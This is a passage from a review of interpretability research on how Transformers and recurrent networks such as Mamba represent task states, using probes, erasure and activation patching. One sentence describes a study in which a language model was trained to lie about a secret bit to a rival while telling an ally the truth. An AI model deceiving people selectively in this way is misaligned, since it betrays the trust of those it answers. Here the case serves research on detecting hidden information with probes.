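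*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) partly reconciles the two accounts. It reports that the networks learn a small set of vectors, which the matrices from the first account only reorder. The combined explanation was precise enough to prove a minimum accuracy for a trained network without trying every input. For 45% of the S5 networks, the proven minimum was at least 95%, while the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. For the rest, the proof doesn't show that the explanation is complete, so whether all these networks share one algorithm is still partly open.

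### How much recurrent networks differ

The studies of addition and group composition covered only Transformers and MLPs. Most of the evidence on recurrent networks comes from computational neuroscience, where researchers train networks on simple laboratory tasks and compare them with brains. These networks usually have a single recurrent layer, so researchers study how the network's memory changes over time rather than at which layer something appears.

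In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 400 networks on each of three tasks. In one task, the network received two pulses and had to produce a third after a delay equal to the one between them. Some networks passed through the same sequence of internal states when measuring the delay and when reproducing it, while others used separate sequences. In another task, the network had to remember the size of a pulse, which it could do with either a nearly constant state or a repeating cycle. On each task, the 400 networks fell into a small number of types. Networks of different types performed equally well on the training range but often failed in different ways outside it.

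Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, found much less variety. In one of their tasks, the network receives two noisy signals and must output the running total of whichever signal a cue selects. They trained 40 networks on this task, using ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. All 40 stored the total as a position along a line of nearly stable states, and a linear map could predict one network's activity from another's almost perfectly.

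Training runs can converge on one solution even when the task allows others. When Qian and Pehlevan penalized a new network for resembling the earlier ones, it solved the task with oscillating activity instead, and the signal that the cue had not selected became harder to read linearly. The ordinary runs therefore agreed because training favored simple solutions.

Some parts of a solution may also be more consistent across training runs than others. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), the group of neurons behind the theta rhythm was relatively independent of the rest in most runs, but the relations between the groups behind three other rhythms varied.

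Such differences may depend partly on how tightly the task constrains the network. Yamins and Nayebi's theory predicts that harder tasks produce more similar networks. In support, they cite *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, in which Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, including remembering the last signal on several channels and tracking a position from movements. For each setting, Huang and colleagues trained 50 networks from different starting weights until they reached a similar error. They made the tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring an additional output.

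On harder tasks, the networks' activity changed over time according to more similar rules, and the networks behaved more alike on sequences longer than those in training. Their weights, however, were less similar, even after Huang and colleagues matched up the units as well as possible. Widening the networks, while holding constant how strongly training reshaped their features, made the rules, behavior and weights all more similar.

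Huang and colleagues also compared activity patterns with SVCCA, a method that looks for matching directions in two networks. By this measure, harder tasks did not have the same effect. What a linear probe detects is closer to what SVCCA measures than to the rules for how activity changes over time. Harder tasks may therefore lead recurrent networks to more similar computations without making probe results agree from one run to the next.

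## Erasure experiments: whether a readable layer is one the model needs

A probe can detect information that a network never uses, or information that the network has finished using by that layer. A layer profile therefore doesn't show where a computation happens, even if every training run produces the same profile. To find out what a network uses, researchers change its activations while it runs and check whether its answers change.

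Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing with causal intervention in a 12-layer vision transformer that counts the objects in an image. They copied activations from a run on one image into a run on another with a different count. In the middle layers, copying the activations of a single object could switch the answer to the other image's count, although probes read the count only weakly there. Probe accuracy at the same positions peaked in the last layers, at over 90%, but copying the activations there no longer changed the answer.

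A probe can also read information at a position that passes on something else. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained 10-layer Transformers to output digit D of a number N in base B, which is ⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ mod B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15. One natural method starts by computing N/Bᴰ, and a linear probe recovered this quotient almost perfectly at the position that holds D (R² = 0.96, where 1 is perfect). The researchers then replaced what the output positions received from that position with the values from another input. If the other input differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed, although the quotient was different. If it differed only in D, the network gave the other input's answer 99.8% of the time. These results show that the output positions were getting D from there, not the quotient. Probes could also recover much of the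 quotient from the network before it was trained.

### Deleting the direction a probe finds

A common test of whether a network needs some information is to delete the probe's direction. If ŵ is that direction, scaled to length one, the ablation replaces each activation vector h with

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

and lets the network continue. Researchers usually take a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the network needs the information, and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the information. Jiang's revised paper argues that it does not.

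Suppose y is either +1 or −1 and a layer stores it twice, as h = (y, y). A probe that uses only the first coordinate is perfectly accurate. Deleting the probe's direction leaves h′ = (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe trained on h′ can read y from the second coordinate without error. The layer still contains y, but the effect on the network's answers depends on which coordinate its later layers use. Accuracy collapses if they use the first and doesn't change if they use the second.

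The check is therefore to train a new probe after the deletion. In a Transformer trained on Dyck depth, Jiang found that probe accuracy at layer 0 was 1.000 both before the deletion and for the new probe afterwards. In a Mamba trained on parity, accuracy at layer 3 went from 0.987 to 0.988. Deleting every direction the original probe used, ten for the eleven possible depths, did not prevent the recovery either. After one deletion, the new probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 four-layer networks. The other two were Mambas trained on parity, and only one of them lost much accuracy.

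The example works because the probe uses only one of the two coordinates. A probe that weighted them equally would point along (1, 1), and deleting that direction would erase both copies. With two classes, the direction to delete runs from one class's average activation to the other's. A probe's direction usually differs from this one because it is also chosen to reduce the effect of unrelated variation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction in which a network stores a feature can be almost at right angles to the direction used to read it. Deleting the reading direction would then leave the stored vector almost unchanged.

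A probe can also fail when nothing has been deleted and the information is still there. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained a language model to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with the ally got the bit almost exactly backwards in conversations with the rival, but a probe trained on both kinds read it perfectly from the same activations. After a deletion, a new probe doesn't always recover fully. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), deleting one learned direction lowered a probe's R² from 0.791 to 0.499. The outcome depends on how redundantly the network stores the information, so it is worth training a new probe after deletion in each network.

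Results are easy to overstate without the check. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) calls a probe's direction in a vision transformer "load-bearing" because deleting it raised the probe's error in estimating distance by 49% to 165%, while deleting a random direction raised it by less than 1%. But the old probe in the two-coordinate example would fail just as badly, even though the information is still in place.

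A large drop in accuracy after erasure is informative, although Jiang concludes that neither a large drop nor a small one can show whether the network needs the information. On Dyck depth, deleting the probe's direction reduced the networks' accuracy by close to a third, while deleting random directions with similar variance barely reduced it. The later layers must therefore rely on the probe's direction. Their weights are fixed, so they can't switch to another copy of the information as a new probe could. A drop near zero is less informative, because the later layers may be using a different copy.

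A small drop can also come from the way the researcher fits the probe. Researchers often rescale every coordinate to the same variance before training, then convert the probe's direction back. The conversion divides each weight by the coordinate's original spread, so a coordinate that hardly varies can dominate the converted direction. In the fine-tuned Mamba-130M models, the probe's direction for parity carried on average no more variance than a random direction. Deleting it lowered accuracy by 0.02%, but this is weak evidence about whether the model uses parity. Jiang now disregards single-direction results when the probe's direction carries less than three times the variance of a random one.

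### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

To remove the information more thoroughly, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, which repeats the deletion until probes stop working:

1. Train a linear probe on the layer's activations and delete its direction.
2. Train a new probe on what is left, and delete its direction too.
3. Continue until no new probe does better than chance, or until the number of deleted directions reaches a fixed limit. Jiang allowed 100 directions in the four-layer networks, whose residual stream has 128 dimensions, and 256 in the pretrained models.
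4. Run the network with all k directions deleted at that layer and measure its accuracy.
5. Repeat the run with k random directions deleted instead.

The last step is necessary because deleting many directions can damage a network regardless of what information they carry. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues had already combined this kind of erasure with a test of the model's behavior, which they called amnesic probing. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) also used separate probes to check whether such interventions remove the target completely and leave other information intact.

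Jiang reports the damage as a relative drop, the share of its above-chance accuracy that the network loses. Chance is 50% for parity, so a parity network that falls from 100% to 60% has a relative drop of 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. The table gives the average relative drop after full erasure at the first layer where the state is readable. The drop after erasing the same number of random directions is in brackets.

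| Architecture | Parity | S3 | Dyck depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.945 (0.001) | 0.968 (0.039) | 0.932 (0.586) |
| Mamba | 0.464 (0.000) | 0.974 (0.010) | 0.699 (0.307) |
| Mamba-2 | 0.972 (0.000) | 0.981 (0.021) | 0.850 (0.354) |

In nine of the ten combinations of architecture (including the LSTM and the GRU) with parity or S3, the relative drop was between 0.78 and 0.98, while erasing random directions caused a drop of at most 0.04. By this measure, the networks depend heavily on the state that the probes read, whatever their architecture.

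These drops are less surprising than they look, because on parity and S3 the first readable layer was the last layer in every architecture. Only a normalization step and the output layer come after it. The output layer is itself a linear classifier, so if no linear probe can read the state, the output layer shouldn't be able to either. The result confirms that the erasure works, but it can't show whether the networks needed the state at any earlier layer.

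Mamba on parity is the exception, with an average drop of only 0.46. The standard deviation was 0.40 over four runs, so some runs lost much more than others. One possible explanation is that part of the state survived in a nonlinear form. The final normalization, a nonlinear step that divides each vector by a measure of its size, could make that trace usable again. Jiang acknowledges that the method removes only what a linear probe can find and leaves open how to erase a nonlinear encoding.

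On Dyck depth, the state is readable earlier in the network, so erasing it there could reveal more about how the rest of the network uses it. But removing it completely takes most of the layer's 128 dimensions, and deleting that many random directions is also very damaging. In the Transformer, the random deletion alone reduced performance by 0.586. This damage starts to climb beyond about 32 directions, a quarter of the total. Jiang therefore compares the architectures on Dyck depth with 32 directions deleted in each, which keeps the random damage low but doesn't fully erase the depth.

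A different erasure method might avoid this compromise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) removed grammatical information from BERT, an older Transformer language model, and tested how well it still predicted words. With iterative nullspace projection, erasing each word's grammatical role took 779 projections and lowered accuracy from 94% to 9%. The same number of random projections lowered it to 5%, so the first drop isn't evidence that BERT used the grammatical roles. Mean projection, which deletes the directions between class averages, took only 41 projections for the 41 roles and lowered accuracy to 79%, compared with 94% for 41 random projections. LEACE, a related method proven to remove all linear information, lowered it to 87%.

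As a further check, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave BERT back the correct grammatical labels. Accuracy returned to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, which suggests that the missing labels had caused most of the loss. It returned to only 87% after nullspace projection. With eleven possible depths, either of the two newer methods, mean projection or LEACE, would need to delete about eleven directions, far fewer than Jiang had to delete. The random control matches the number of deleted directions but not how much of the layer's activity they carry, and restoring the correct state would address this weakness.

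In the fine-tuned pretrained models, erasing the larger set of directions showed that both models used parity much more than deleting a single direction had suggested. When only the parity probe's direction was deleted, Pythia-160M lost 0.036 of its accuracy above chance and Mamba-130M lost almost nothing. With the larger set deleted, Pythia lost 0.71 and Mamba 0.89, while deleting random sets of the same size led to losses below 0.03. Probes could still read parity above chance afterwards, so full erasure might have reduced accuracy further. The experiment covered only one model of each architecture, both small by current standards.

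### Reading and editing the same vector

The June version of the paper did report such a difference between architectures. On Dyck depth, deleting the probe's direction at layer 7 lowered Pythia-160M's accuracy by 81 percentage points, while deleting it at any layer of Mamba-130M lowered accuracy by less than 5. Jiang concluded that Pythia had a bottleneck in its middle layers, whereas Mamba spread the state over so many directions that deleting any one had little effect.

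Much of this difference came from the software. A Mamba block returns its new output m separately from the residual r that has accumulated before it, and the residual stream after the block is their sum:

h = m + r.

The experiment fitted the probe to one vector and deleted the probe's direction from another. The two vectors, r and h, come from the same stream, but r is read one block earlier. They differed by about 31% of the stream's size in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end. Deleting a direction from the wrong vector doesn't cause an error, so the researcher gets no warning that the result is meaningless.

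In the revision, Jiang uses h for every measurement. To change h to h′, the code sets the block's output to m′ = h′ − r, so that r + m′ equals h′. With this correction, Mamba did have fragile layers. Its relative drop peaked at 46% at layer 19, while Pythia's peaked at 30% at layer 7. The standard deviations are about 20 percentage points with four runs each, so the difference between the peaks is about 1.2 standard errors. Jiang no longer claims that only Pythia has a bottleneck, and the data don't support the opposite claim either.

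Pythia had a similar mismatch because its software stores the last layer's vector after the final normalization, while the deletions changed the vector before that normalization. The June version compared two sets of directions at that layer and concluded that bracket depth in Python code was readable from a few directions but depended on many more. Jiang now rejects the comparison because it involved two different vectors.

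### Where the probe peaks and where deletion does most damage

Jiang compared the layer where the probe was most accurate with the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage, using the same vector throughout. Layers are numbered from 0, and the drops are relative.

| Model and task | Last layer | Probe peak | Drop at probe peak | Ablation peak | Drop at ablation peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
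| Pythia-160M, Dyck depth | 11 | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% ± 19.0 |
| Pythia-410M, Dyck depth | 23 | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% ± 23.0 |
| Mamba-130M, Dyck depth | 23 | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% ± 19.9 |
| Pythia-160M, parity | 11 | 11 | 3.6% | 11 | 3.6% ± 6.4 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 23 | 23 | 0.02% | none | none |

On Dyck depth, erasure hurt all three models most several layers before the probe reached its highest accuracy. The gap is clearest in Mamba, where the drop caused by erasure shrank from 46% to under 1% over the last four layers while the probe's accuracy rose to 99%. On parity, erasure hurt Pythia most where the probe was most accurate, and Mamba had no clear peak in the effect of erasure, so the separation appears on only one of the two tasks.

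The exact distance between the peaks means little in Pythia, because probe accuracy is close to its maximum from layer 6 onward and small fluctuations determine which layer counts as the peak. The same problem arose in the small Mambas trained on Dyck depth. In two runs the highest accuracy was at layer 2, where deletion caused a drop of 12% to 14%, and in the other two it was at layer 3, where deletion caused no drop. Averaging the four drops would have made the networks look very different, although the difference came from the choice of layer. Jiang summarized the layer profiles by picking the first layer close to the best, which avoids this problem.

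The ablation peak doesn't show where the computation happens either. It shows where the later layers rely most on one particular direction, because the ablation deletes only that direction and leaves the information in the layer. The peak can also move when the erasure method changes. *LEACE* (2023) repeated an earlier experiment that erased part-of-speech information from BERT. Nullspace projection did the most damage at layer 6, after removing hundreds of dimensions, while the more precise LEACE method did the most damage at layer 11.

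These peaks also don't follow the architecture. The ablation peak for Dyck depth is 64% of the way through the layers in Pythia-160M, 39% in Pythia-410M and 83% in Mamba-130M, so the two Transformers are further apart than Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. The spread in Pythia-410M is larger than its average drop, so this ordering could change with more runs.

Jiang deleted all the directions that a parity probe or an S3 probe used, and at most layers of both Pythia-160M and Mamba this did no more damage than deleting random directions. For parity, this was true at 10 of Pythia's 12 layers and 22 of Mamba's 24. For Dyck depth, deleting the probe's directions began to do clearly more damage than random deletions at layer 1 in Pythia but only at layer 13 in Mamba, which matches the earlier rise of Pythia's layer profile.

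### Copying a state into another run

*Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that deletion tests whether a network can work without some information, while activation patching tests whether that information is enough to produce the answer.

Jiang used patching on the fine-tuned Mamba-130M models. Each test paired two sequences with different correct answers at a position in the middle. Jiang copied the vector at that position from the first run into the second and left every other position unchanged. The score was

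r = (patched − second run)/(first run − second run),

where each term is the network's score for the first sequence's correct answer. A value of 0 means that copying did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the score. At layer 22, the average was 0.975 on parity and 0.984 on Dyck depth. The vector at that position was therefore almost enough to determine the answer, although deleting the probe's direction near the end of the network had almost no effect.

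Layer 22 is the second-to-last layer, so only one later block could use information from the other positions. At layer 23 the score must be 1, because no later block mixes positions. High recovery this late shows that the answer has reached that position but doesn't show where the network computed it. Patching each layer in turn, as Li and colleagues did in their experiments on permutations, would be more informative.

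Sharma and colleagues combined deletion with patching in two-layer Transformers that predict closing brackets. Deleting the directions that encode bracket depth had little effect on accuracy. Deleting up to eight directions that encode the distance between brackets in the nesting structure also had little effect, lowering accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, whereas deleting eight random directions lowered it by 48.5. But preventing each closing bracket from attending to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. Consistent with this, patching in activations from before the second layer's attention restored almost nothing, while patching them in from after it restored the answer completely.

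Deletion had only a small effect, but the network may still use the information. Sharma and colleagues don't report fitting new probes after the deletion, which would test whether any of the information remained. They also found that removing the probe's directions from the inputs to the attention calculation greatly reduced attention to the matching bracket. They had fitted their probes after the final layer, where a deletion comes too late to affect attention. So whether the network appeared to need the information depended on where they removed it.

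The layer that a network needs can also vary between training runs. One of Sharma and colleagues' additional runs reached similar accuracy but used attention in its first layer, instead of its second, to find the matching bracket. They saw the same variation when they trained Transformers to match a verb to its subject. In three of four runs, blocking one connection in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth run partly used the first layer, and its accuracy fell sharply only when they blocked the connection in both layers.

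## Intervention experiments on in-context recall

Activation patching can also show whether different architectures solve the same task in different ways. The clearest results come from associative recall. The input is a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and the network must output that key's value. For A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, the answer is 3. The pairs change with every sequence, so the network can't store them in its weights. Unlike parity, which requires one bit of state, this task requires the network to keep every pair, because any key may come back.

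### Induction and direct retrieval

*Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two mechanisms. In one, induction, the network first stores the key at the value's position, so that the position of the 3 also records that a C came before it. A later layer uses the final C, called the query, to find that position and copy the 3. A Transformer needs two layers for this because, in the first layer, the query can find the earlier C, but the positions of that C and the 3 don't yet hold information about each other.

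In direct retrieval, a single layer performs the whole recall and writes the answer at the query's position. This suits a layer with a memory, which can store each pair as it appears and look up the right one when the query appears.

Arora and colleagues trained two-layer networks of seven architectures on sequences with 32 pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols. Their widths ranged from 16 to 256, and each network used the best learning rate from a wide range. The architectures were a standard Transformer (labeled "Attention"), Based, BaseConv, H3, Hyena, Mamba and DeltaNet. Based alternates between short convolutions, which mix each position with the few before it, and linear attention, a variant of attention that can run with a fixed-size memory. BaseConv uses only convolutions, and H3 and Hyena are earlier alternatives to attention.

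To find the mechanism, they used a corrupt-and-restore test:

1. Run the network on the original sequence and save its activations.
2. Replace the first C with a different key, so that the query no longer has a match. The probability of the correct answer collapses.
3. Run the corrupted sequence again, but at one position put back the saved vector that enters the second layer.
4. Check whether the probability of the correct answer recovers.

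Recovery at the value's position means that the first layer had moved the key there, which is induction. Recovery at the query means that the first layer had fetched the answer. If recovery occurs only at the key's position, the second layer does the whole retrieval. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, in per cent, at each architecture's best width.

| Architecture | Width | Original | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
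|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 256 | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 128 | 98.9 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 98.9 | 8.2 |
| Mamba | 256 | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 64 | 85.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 85.3 |
| Hyena | 256 | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 256 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 128 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Attention and Based use induction, while Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena use direct retrieval. BaseConv and H3 barely learned the task. In the networks that did learn it, intervening at one position restores essentially the whole score, while the other two positions restore almost nothing. This contrast is much sharper than in most layer profiles.

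The mechanism varies less than the layer where it occurs. At width 32, Mamba's score recovered to 70.9% at the key and only 3.4% at the query, so this network retrieved the value in its second layer instead of its first. Profiles of the two Mamba networks would differ even though both use direct retrieval.

Mamba doesn't need the second layer. At width 256, its accuracy was 96.25% with one layer and 91.25% with two, while one-layer attention failed. Okpekpe and Orvieto found the same contrast on a version of the task with several queries. In their one-layer networks, extra width improved recall in the recurrent models but not in attention, which needed a second layer.

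The first layer of Based is a convolution that reaches only a few positions back, so it can join a key to the value next to it but can't fetch a value from far away. The lookup therefore has to happen in the second layer. In both Based and the Transformer, the mechanism depends largely on what a single layer can do, not simply on whether the model uses attention or recurrence.

### Inside a single Mamba layer

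In a Mamba layer, the input passes through a short convolution before it reaches the state-space memory. The convolution's window covers the current position and the three before it. When Arora and colleagues shortened the window to one position or removed the convolution, Mamba failed at recall. It learned recall once the window covered two positions.

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out how one layer can do the whole task. They removed Mamba's gates and nonlinearities and let the memory keep everything. Let xₜ be the symbol at position t, written as a list of 0s with a single 1. The convolution places xₜ₋₁ next to xₜ, and the memory H stores the two as a pair:

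Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ + xₜxₜ₋₁ᵀ.

When the query arrives, the layer multiplies the memory by it, which gives

yₜ = Hₜxₜ = Σ x_τ (x_τ₋₁ · xₜ), summed over all positions τ up to t.

The product in brackets is 1 if the symbol just before position τ matches the query and 0 otherwise. In A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, the query is the final C, and only the 3 comes right after an earlier C, so the output is 3. Without the convolution, the layer would have no xₜ₋₁ to store beside xₜ.

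With 8,192 symbols, this memory would need about 67 million entries. A trained network compresses it by giving the symbols vectors with fewer dimensions that are nearly at right angles to each other, which causes some interference between pairs. Koren and colleagues showed that the number of memory entries must then grow in proportion to the number of pairs times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. This may be why Mamba's recall kept improving up to width 256 in Arora and colleagues' experiments, whereas attention, which keeps every position available, was already perfect at width 32.

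The trained version of the simplified network matched this account. Its combined weights compared the query almost only with stored keys and sent almost only stored values to the output. The network recalled nearly perfectly with a two-position convolution and failed completely without one.

Arora and colleagues applied their corrupt-and-restore test to the output of the convolution in the full Mamba. Of the ten networks that had learned the task to some degree, only one had the key at the value's position, where they had expected to find it. In the other nine, the first layer's convolution moved information about the key to the next key's position. In the example, information about C arrives at F. The four-position window there covers 2, C, 3 and F, so it includes the whole pair. The simplified network's two-position window can't reach from F back to C, so that network has to join the pair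 at the value.

Mamba therefore also joins a key to its value before the lookup, but does both within one layer. The convolution joins them, and the state-space memory does the lookup. Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba performs induction, defined as a two-stage process, although it would not qualify under a definition that requires two layers. *Towards Universality*, which compared learned features, likewise found that the induction circuits of Mamba and a Transformer have a similar structure. But a probe between the layers should find a difference. In the Transformer, the key would be readable at the value's position, while in most of the Mambas the answer would already be at the query.

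Okpekpe and Orvieto report that adding a convolution also lets a one-layer Transformer solve the several-query version of the task. The number of layers needed for recall therefore depends heavily on whether some part of the layer can combine information from neighbouring positions.

### Whether Mamba needs the convolution

Okpekpe and Orvieto nevertheless disagree that Mamba depends on its convolution. In their experiments, Mamba could still recall information after they removed either the convolution or the gating. Because Mamba's recall is very sensitive to the learning rate, a network without a convolution might fail because it was poorly tuned.

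Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested this by switching the convolution on and off in small one-layer networks while keeping memory size fixed. With 32 pairs and a shared learning rate, the convolution raised recall (1 is perfect) from 0.151 to 0.592 in Mamba-2 and from 0.518 to 0.983 in Gated DeltaNet.

Tuning changed the result for Gated DeltaNet but not for Mamba-2. Gated DeltaNet without a convolution reached 0.870 at its best learning rate, against 0.999 with one, so most of the original gap came from training. Mamba-2 without a convolution never scored above 0.172. However, Boesch and Wee used their own implementation of Mamba-2, which trained less well than the official one. The official version scored 0.867 with its convolution, at the same memory size. Boesch and Wee's results support a large role for the convolution in Mamba-2,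 but they come from networks only 32 numbers wide and don't show what a larger, well-tuned Mamba could do without it.

The convolution also accounted for much of the apparent difference between types of memory update. Boesch and Wee compared a DeltaNet-like update with a simpler one, closer to Mamba's, in otherwise identical networks. The DeltaNet-like update scored about 0.3 higher when neither network had a convolution, but only 0.034 higher when both did. Comparing a DeltaNet without a convolution to a Mamba with one therefore largely measures the effect of the convolution.

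A network can also fail at a task its architecture is able to solve because of how it was trained. In a harder test, Boesch and Wee placed a long stretch of irrelevant symbols between four pairs and the query. Recurrent networks stayed at chance in all 45 runs, while attention was perfect in all 15. Fixed-size memory does not seem to fully explain this failure, because seven of ten runs of a Gated DeltaNet variant solved the task when training included short as well as long gaps. One of ten did when the gap stayed long and training only added more queries per sequence.

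### Recall from a tree

In ordinary associative recall, the value always comes right after its key, which suits a short convolution. Arora and colleagues designed a second task, Associative Treecall, where the distance between them varies. A random grammar generates each sequence as a tree, and the query asks for the parent of a symbol. A comparable task in English would be to read "John had chicken and Mary had pork" and answer "Who ate the chicken?"

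The mechanisms were broadly the same as before. Attention and Based used induction, as did BaseConv, which had failed at ordinary recall. The other architectures used direct retrieval, in either the first or the second layer. Mamba matched or outperformed every other architecture at every width, even though its convolution can't cover the longer distances. Arora and colleagues also held out a fifth of the possible query-answer combinations from training. The mechanisms stayed largely the same on these combinations, and induction did not generalize better than direct retrieval overall.

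Removing the convolution had a different effect here. Mamba still learned the task, scoring 93.4% at width 256, slightly above Based. But restoring the value's position now brought back most of the lost performance, so Mamba had switched to two-layer induction. Without a convolution to join the symbols inside the layer, the first layer's memory apparently joined them and the second layer did the lookup. Mamba can use either mechanism on the same task, depending on whether it has the convolution, which is a small component.

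It is less clear why Mamba could do without the convolution on trees but not on ordinary recall. Arora and colleagues point to the variable distances, which a convolution with fixed weights handles poorly. But the tree task also had 20 symbols instead of 8,192, twice as many passes through the training data, and some pairs that were more likely than others. Any of these differences could have made two-layer induction easier to learn.

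### The convolution in state tracking

The convolution's importance also varies across the formal tasks. Removing it from Jiang's Mambas lowered accuracy on S3 and parity but not on Dyck depth. Jiang ran both versions on the same software, and removing the convolution cut only about 0.5% of the parameters, so differences in code or network size probably don't explain the drops in accuracy.

Jiang appears to have measured these losses on strings of 120 symbols, three times the training length. The full network scored 75% on parity in this comparison, close to Mamba's 77% at that length in the earlier test. So the losses on S3 and parity show that the convolution helps Mamba handle longer strings, rather than that Mamba can't track a state without it. In contrast, Arora and colleagues' networks scored close to zero on ordinary recall without the convolution, even at the length they were trained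 on.

Jiang concludes that the convolution matters most when the order of neighbouring inputs matters. This fits S3 and recall but not parity, which doesn't depend on order. Alternatively, the convolution and the nonlinearity after it may combine neighbouring inputs before they reach the memory. In parity, for instance, two 1s in a row cancel out. Dyck depth would gain little from this, because the memory can add up the brackets itself. Jiang did not test this explanation, but it is compatible with Boesch and Wee's finding that adding a convolution to Gated DeltaNet improved its tracking of S5 at all four sequence lengths they tried, from 2 to 16 moves.

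### Gather-and-aggregate heads in language models

In large language models, the two families look more alike. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) studied how pretrained models answer MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. A model must answer with the letter of the right option, so it has to both know the answer and retrieve its letter from the question.

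Researchers found that both Transformers and state-space models retrieve the right option from the context in two stages. A "gather" head collects the content of each option at the option's last symbol, usually a line break. An "aggregate" head in a later layer then reads these summaries from the final position and picks out the right one. A state-space layer has no attention weights, but its update is linear, so one can calculate how much each earlier position contributes to each later one and compare the result directly with a Transformer's attention pattern.

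Bick and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a Transformer; Falcon-Mamba-7B, a Mamba model; and Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model. They removed each model's upper layers, stopping just before MMLU accuracy would have collapsed. In the last two remaining layers, they kept only the heads they suspected of gathering or aggregating. In Falcon-Mamba, these heads are single channels, four in each layer. They then removed the gathering heads, the aggregating heads, or both. The table gives MMLU accuracy in per cent, where guessing gives 25.

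| Model | Both groups kept | Gather removed | Aggregate removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Llamba-8B | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

Scores on tests that mainly require knowledge hardly changed, so the heads contribute to retrieval specifically. Bick and colleagues also allowed the gather heads to read only within each option and the aggregate heads to read only the options' last symbols. They report that all three models maintained their accuracy.

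Llamba's critical heads are in the same layers as Llama's, 16 and 17 of 32. This is weak evidence that the two families converge, because Llamba's developers trained it to imitate Llama layer by layer. Falcon-Mamba is better evidence, since it did not learn from Llama in this way. Its critical channels are in layers 35 and 36 of 64, also about halfway through the network.

State-space models carry out the second stage less precisely. Their aggregate heads also pick up information from symbols near the summaries, and the stage is spread across several weaker heads. Bick and colleagues trained each Mamba-2 layer separately to copy the corresponding Llama layer. The assembled model scored 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. Restoring Llama's original layer 17 raised the score to 50%, and restoring only one of that layer's heads raised it to 44%. Restoring most other layers made little difference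 or lowered the score. In Zamba2-7B, a hybrid trained with both kinds of layer, disabling nine attention heads lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 34.9%, although all the state-space layers remained intact.

Bick and colleagues note that their results appear to contradict those of Arora and colleagues, who found different mechanisms in the two families. They attribute this to the difference between small networks trained on artificial tasks and language models trained on ordinary text. Arora and colleagues suggest that their results for Mamba without a convolution may explain the induction-like behavior of the larger models. An answer option is often longer than four symbols, so a short convolution can't collect it at one position, and a state-space layer has to do so instead. However, Mamba with its convolution still used direct retrieval on the tree task, where many of the distances were also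 too long for the convolution, so distance alone is not a sufficient explanation.

The two studies describe the same general procedure, in which the network first gathers related information at one position and then uses the query to find it. This happens within one layer in the small Mambas and across two layers in the large ones. The evidence for two separate stages is weaker in the large state-space models than in Llama. Removing either group of heads reduced Llama to guessing, as expected if each stage depends on the other, but left Falcon-Mamba at 36% to 39%. Some of Falcon-Mamba's retrieval may take place within a single layer, or other parts of the model may do some of the gathering. Applying the corrupt-and-restore test to Falcon-Mamba at the last symbol of each option could help to distinguish these possibilities.

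## Experiments where the optimal internal state is known

In parity, permutation composition and Dyck depth, the input determines the state completely. Most sequences leave some uncertainty, as when half a sentence only makes some continuations more likely than others. To study such cases, researchers train networks on artificial random processes simple enough that they can calculate the best possible prediction at every position. The calculation also shows what information about the past an optimal predictor needs, so they know before training what to look for in the network.

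### Belief states

These experiments usually generate the training data with a hidden Markov model. It has a fixed number of hidden states, and at each step it moves between them at random and produces a visible symbol, with probabilities that depend on the states. The network receives only the symbols and learns to predict the next one. An ideal predictor can't observe the hidden state, so it keeps a probability for each state. This list of probabilities is called the belief state.

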